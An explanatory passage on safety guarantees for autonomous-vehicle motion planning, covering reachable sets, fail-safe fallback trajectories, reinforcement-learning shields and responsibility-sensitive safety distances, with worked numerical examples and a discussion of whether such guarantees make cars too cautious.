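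A car with a top speed of 25 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² takes 5 seconds to stop. If planning takes half a second, each plan must cover 5.5 seconds, and the sensors must reach as far as the car could travel in 6 seconds at top speed, which is 150 metres. That is more than twice the car's stopping distance of 62.5 metres, because the calculation ignores the car slowing down as it brakes. Each extra second of planning adds 50 metres to the required range, so if planning takes 3 seconds, the sensors must reach 275 metres.

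In 1,000 simulated trials, a 20-centimetre-long vehicle drove towards a goal past up to ten stationary obstacles and never hit one. It reached the goal in 82 percent of trials and made an emergency stop in 15 percent. The other 3 percent reached the limit on simulation length. Computing the reachable set had taken 79 hours and up to 150 gigabytes of memory.

The method requires the planner to finish within half a second, but in the trials checking the obstacles could take up to 3 seconds, so Kousik and colleagues paused the simulation until it finished. A real vehicle would have had to brake each time. The trials are therefore better evidence for the method's geometry than for its use in real time.

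In another test, the vehicle stopped in front of a gap it could have driven through. One likely reason is that the error bound, which has to cover a sudden change from full speed to a standstill, applies equally to gentle plans. Kousik and colleagues give an example bound that allows a speed error of $(t-1)^2$ metres per second after $t$ seconds. Over a one-second plan, this adds up to a position error of a third of a metre, which is more than the vehicle's length. Chen and colleagues point out that this method assumes a bound on the model's error, and suggest that FaSTrack could supply one.

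### Keeping a way out

These methods handle errors in the vehicle's own model, and the obstacles in the trials stood still. Benciolini (2024) writes in *Safe and Non-Conservative Handling of Multi-Modal and Unmodeled Uncertainty in Autonomous Driving* that at low speed in a crowded street, such errors usually matter less than uncertainty about what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers will do. A planner could avoid every place another car might reach, but within a few seconds those places cover much of the road.

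Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020) combine two planners in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*. The optimistic planner predicts that each nearby vehicle will continue its current manoeuvre, and it allows a limited probability of collision later in its plan. The other searches for a fail-safe trajectory, which must avoid every position that other vehicles could reach without breaking the traffic rules. This trajectory must also end in a safe terminal set, with the car straight in its lane and able to stop behind whatever is ahead.

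Every 0.2 seconds, the program predicts the state that the first action of the optimistic plan would lead to and searches for a fail-safe trajectory from there. If it finds one, the car carries out the action and stores the trajectory as its new fallback. Otherwise, the car takes the next action of its existing fallback. If the optimistic planner finds no plan, the program searches for a fail-safe trajectory from the car's current state.

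In a lane change, the car can therefore start moving over while it still has a safe way back. It commits only when it also has a safe way to continue in the new lane.

If this car starts with a safe plan, it always has one, like the braking car with its safe terminal set. This property, called recursive feasibility, holds because at each step either the car finds a new fallback or the rest of the old one remains valid.

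The proof assumes that the planner's model matches the real car. Brüdigam and colleagues use a linearized kinematic bicycle model, which has no grip limit. On a wet road, the car may be unable to follow a fallback plan that includes a sharp swerve.

The other assumptions are that other drivers obey the traffic rules and can't brake harder than the car itself. The simulations also limit other vehicles' sideways acceleration to 0.4 m/s², so a vehicle that starts with no sideways speed can move only 0.8 metres sideways within the planner's two-second horizon. A driver who swerves at 2 m/s² to avoid something moves 4 metres in that time, which is more than the width of a lane, and the fallback doesn't allow for this.

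Brüdigam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane motorway with five other vehicles. In the emergency scenario, a car in the left lane brakes to a halt and the one behind it swerves into the centre lane, just as the car being controlled is moving there to overtake. The optimistic planner caused a collision when used alone. With the fallback, the car gave up the lane change, returned to the right lane and overtook later.

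The combined method also completed 1,000 random runs of 25 seconds each without a collision. But the other vehicles kept their lanes and speeds, so these runs hardly tested the fallback. The emergency scenario and the proof are better evidence that the fallback works.

Computing time was also a problem, because the two searches took an average of 0.11 and 0.15 seconds in ordinary traffic, and the car had only 0.2 seconds between actions to run both. If a search finishes late, the car can use its stored fallback, so the guarantee still holds. But on a computer that slow, the car would spend much of its time following fallbacks.

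*Safe and Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Handling Unanticipated Behaviors* (Benciolini, Fink and colleagues, 2024) replaces the second search with a quick test of whether any safe trajectory exists from the next state. The car computes that trajectory only if it needs it. Average computing time fell from 12.3 to 3.9 milliseconds in one motorway scenario and from 23.1 to 10.2 in another.

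Benciolini and colleagues also consider drivers who break the assumptions. A stored fallback can't adapt, so it is safe only against the behaviour it was computed for. If no safe trajectory remains, the 2024 planner minimises the estimated probability of a collision. In one scenario, the traffic ahead stopped more suddenly than the assumptions allowed. The older method braked hard in its lane, while the new one braked and steered left, as several human drivers in the recorded traffic had done. The paper doesn't give a collision probability for either manoeuvre, so it's unclear how much safer the second one was.

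The plan least likely to cause a collision may not have the lowest expected harm. Benciolini and colleagues compare a 40 percent chance of a collision of 10 percent severity to a 30 percent chance of one of 20 percent severity. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected harm of 4 percent for the first and 6 percent for the second, so by that measure the car should accept the more likely collision. They regard the choice between minimizing collision probability and minimizing expected harm as both an ethical and a technical question.

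### Checking one action at a time

A safety check can also work without a complete backup plan. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) describes a "shield", a program that blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. The designers write down the rule and a simple model of the environment, which are used to compute the states in which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those states. The designers don't need to understand how the agent chooses its actions, so a shield can supervise a neural network that is still learning.

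Suppose a car moves along a row of cells. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. To stop from a speed of 3, it has to move 2 cells and then 1, so it needs 3 free cells ahead. If it has 5 free cells and keeps its speed, it will have only 2 left, so the shield makes it slow down. If it has 6, it will have 3 left, so the shield lets it keep its speed.

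The shield's model can have the same faults as a planner's. Suppose the brakes sometimes fail for one step. If the model omits this, the shield still lets the car continue with 6 free cells. If the brakes fail at the next step, the car uses up the last 3 cells while still at a speed of 3, and it crashes. If the model allows any number of failures, no moving car is safe and the shield won't let the car set off. Allowing for one failure is a compromise, as in Pineda and Zilberstein's planners, which allow for one exception. At a speed of 3, the car then needs $3+2+1=6$ free cells.

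Responsibility-sensitive safety is a set of rules for checking a driving decision, whatever planner produced it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that no car can be sure of avoiding every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from hitting it. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

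One of the rules is not to hit a car from behind. Let the rear car's speed be $v_r$ and the front car's $v_f$. The smallest safe distance between them is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

The formula covers the case where the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$. The rear car accelerates at $a$ for a response time $\rho$, which is the worst it is allowed to do, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

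If the gap becomes smaller than $d_{\min}$, the rear car must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder once the response time is over. The formula already allows for this response, so the cars don't collide. The proof is by induction from one dangerous moment to the next, much like the proof of recursive feasibility.

Take two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with $\rho=0.5$ seconds, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=5$ and $b_{\max}=8$ m/s². (These values are invented.) The safe distance is

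$$12.5+0.25+67.6-39.1\approx41.3\text{ metres.}$$

The check is quick because the car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. With five vehicles nearby, it makes five comparisons instead of considering the 243 combinations of what they might do next.

The guarantee depends on the assumed braking rates. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 49.1 metres. With a gap of 41.3 metres, it may hit the front car at nearly 9 metres per second, even if it responds exactly as the rule requires. The rear car can't measure how hard the front car can brake, so somebody has to choose a value.

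### Do guarantees make cars too cautious?

A common objection is that a car with safety guarantees would be too timid to use. Brüdigam and colleagues' results support this. With only the fail-safe planner, their car never overtook in ordinary traffic and stayed behind a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, although its target speed was 27. Too much caution can also be dangerous, for example when a car on a slip road waits for a gap until the road ends.

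The distance formula can be just as strict. In the earlier lane-change example, a car moves in 30 metres ahead of a faster one. With the invented values above, the formula requires 72 metres, so a car that kept to it would reject this gap. Yet if the follower held its speed at first, gentle braking would be enough to avoid a collision. The required distance is longer because the follower might speed up and the car in front might brake hard.

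One reply is that the car can plan optimistically and use worst-case reasoning only to check its plans. In ordinary traffic, Brüdigam and colleagues' fallback never intervened, so the combined method drove exactly like the optimistic planner alone. Its total penalty, mostly for departing from its target speed, was 11, compared with about 40,000 for the fail-safe planner.

This works less well if the optimistic planner keeps proposing actions that lead to trouble, because the car may then alternate between pushing forward and retreating. Brüdigam and colleagues suggest making the optimistic planner less aggressive, which brings back some of the caution. The fail-safe planner also has to look far enough ahead to complete a lane change. Otherwise, it finds no safe end state in the new lane, and the car abandons every attempt before leaving its current lane.

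Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer the objection by replacing the worst case with a reasonable one. If $b_{\max}$ were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. The safe distance in the example would rise from 41.3 to 80.4 metres, and a lane of 5-metre cars could carry about 1,050 cars an hour instead of 1,940. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. Regulators would then decide how much traffic capacity to give up for protection against rare hard braking.

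They also argue that testing can't replace such a proof. A vehicle with a 0.3 percent chance of crashing in each trial would still get through 1,000 trials without a crash about 5 percent of the time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes a fatal accident less than once in a billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to its planning software.

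Engineers still need to test the proof's assumptions, but this takes far less driving. Hard braking is much more common than fatal accidents, so they can measure how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² in ordinary traffic. They also don't have to repeat the measurement each time the planner changes, unless the change affects how other people drive.
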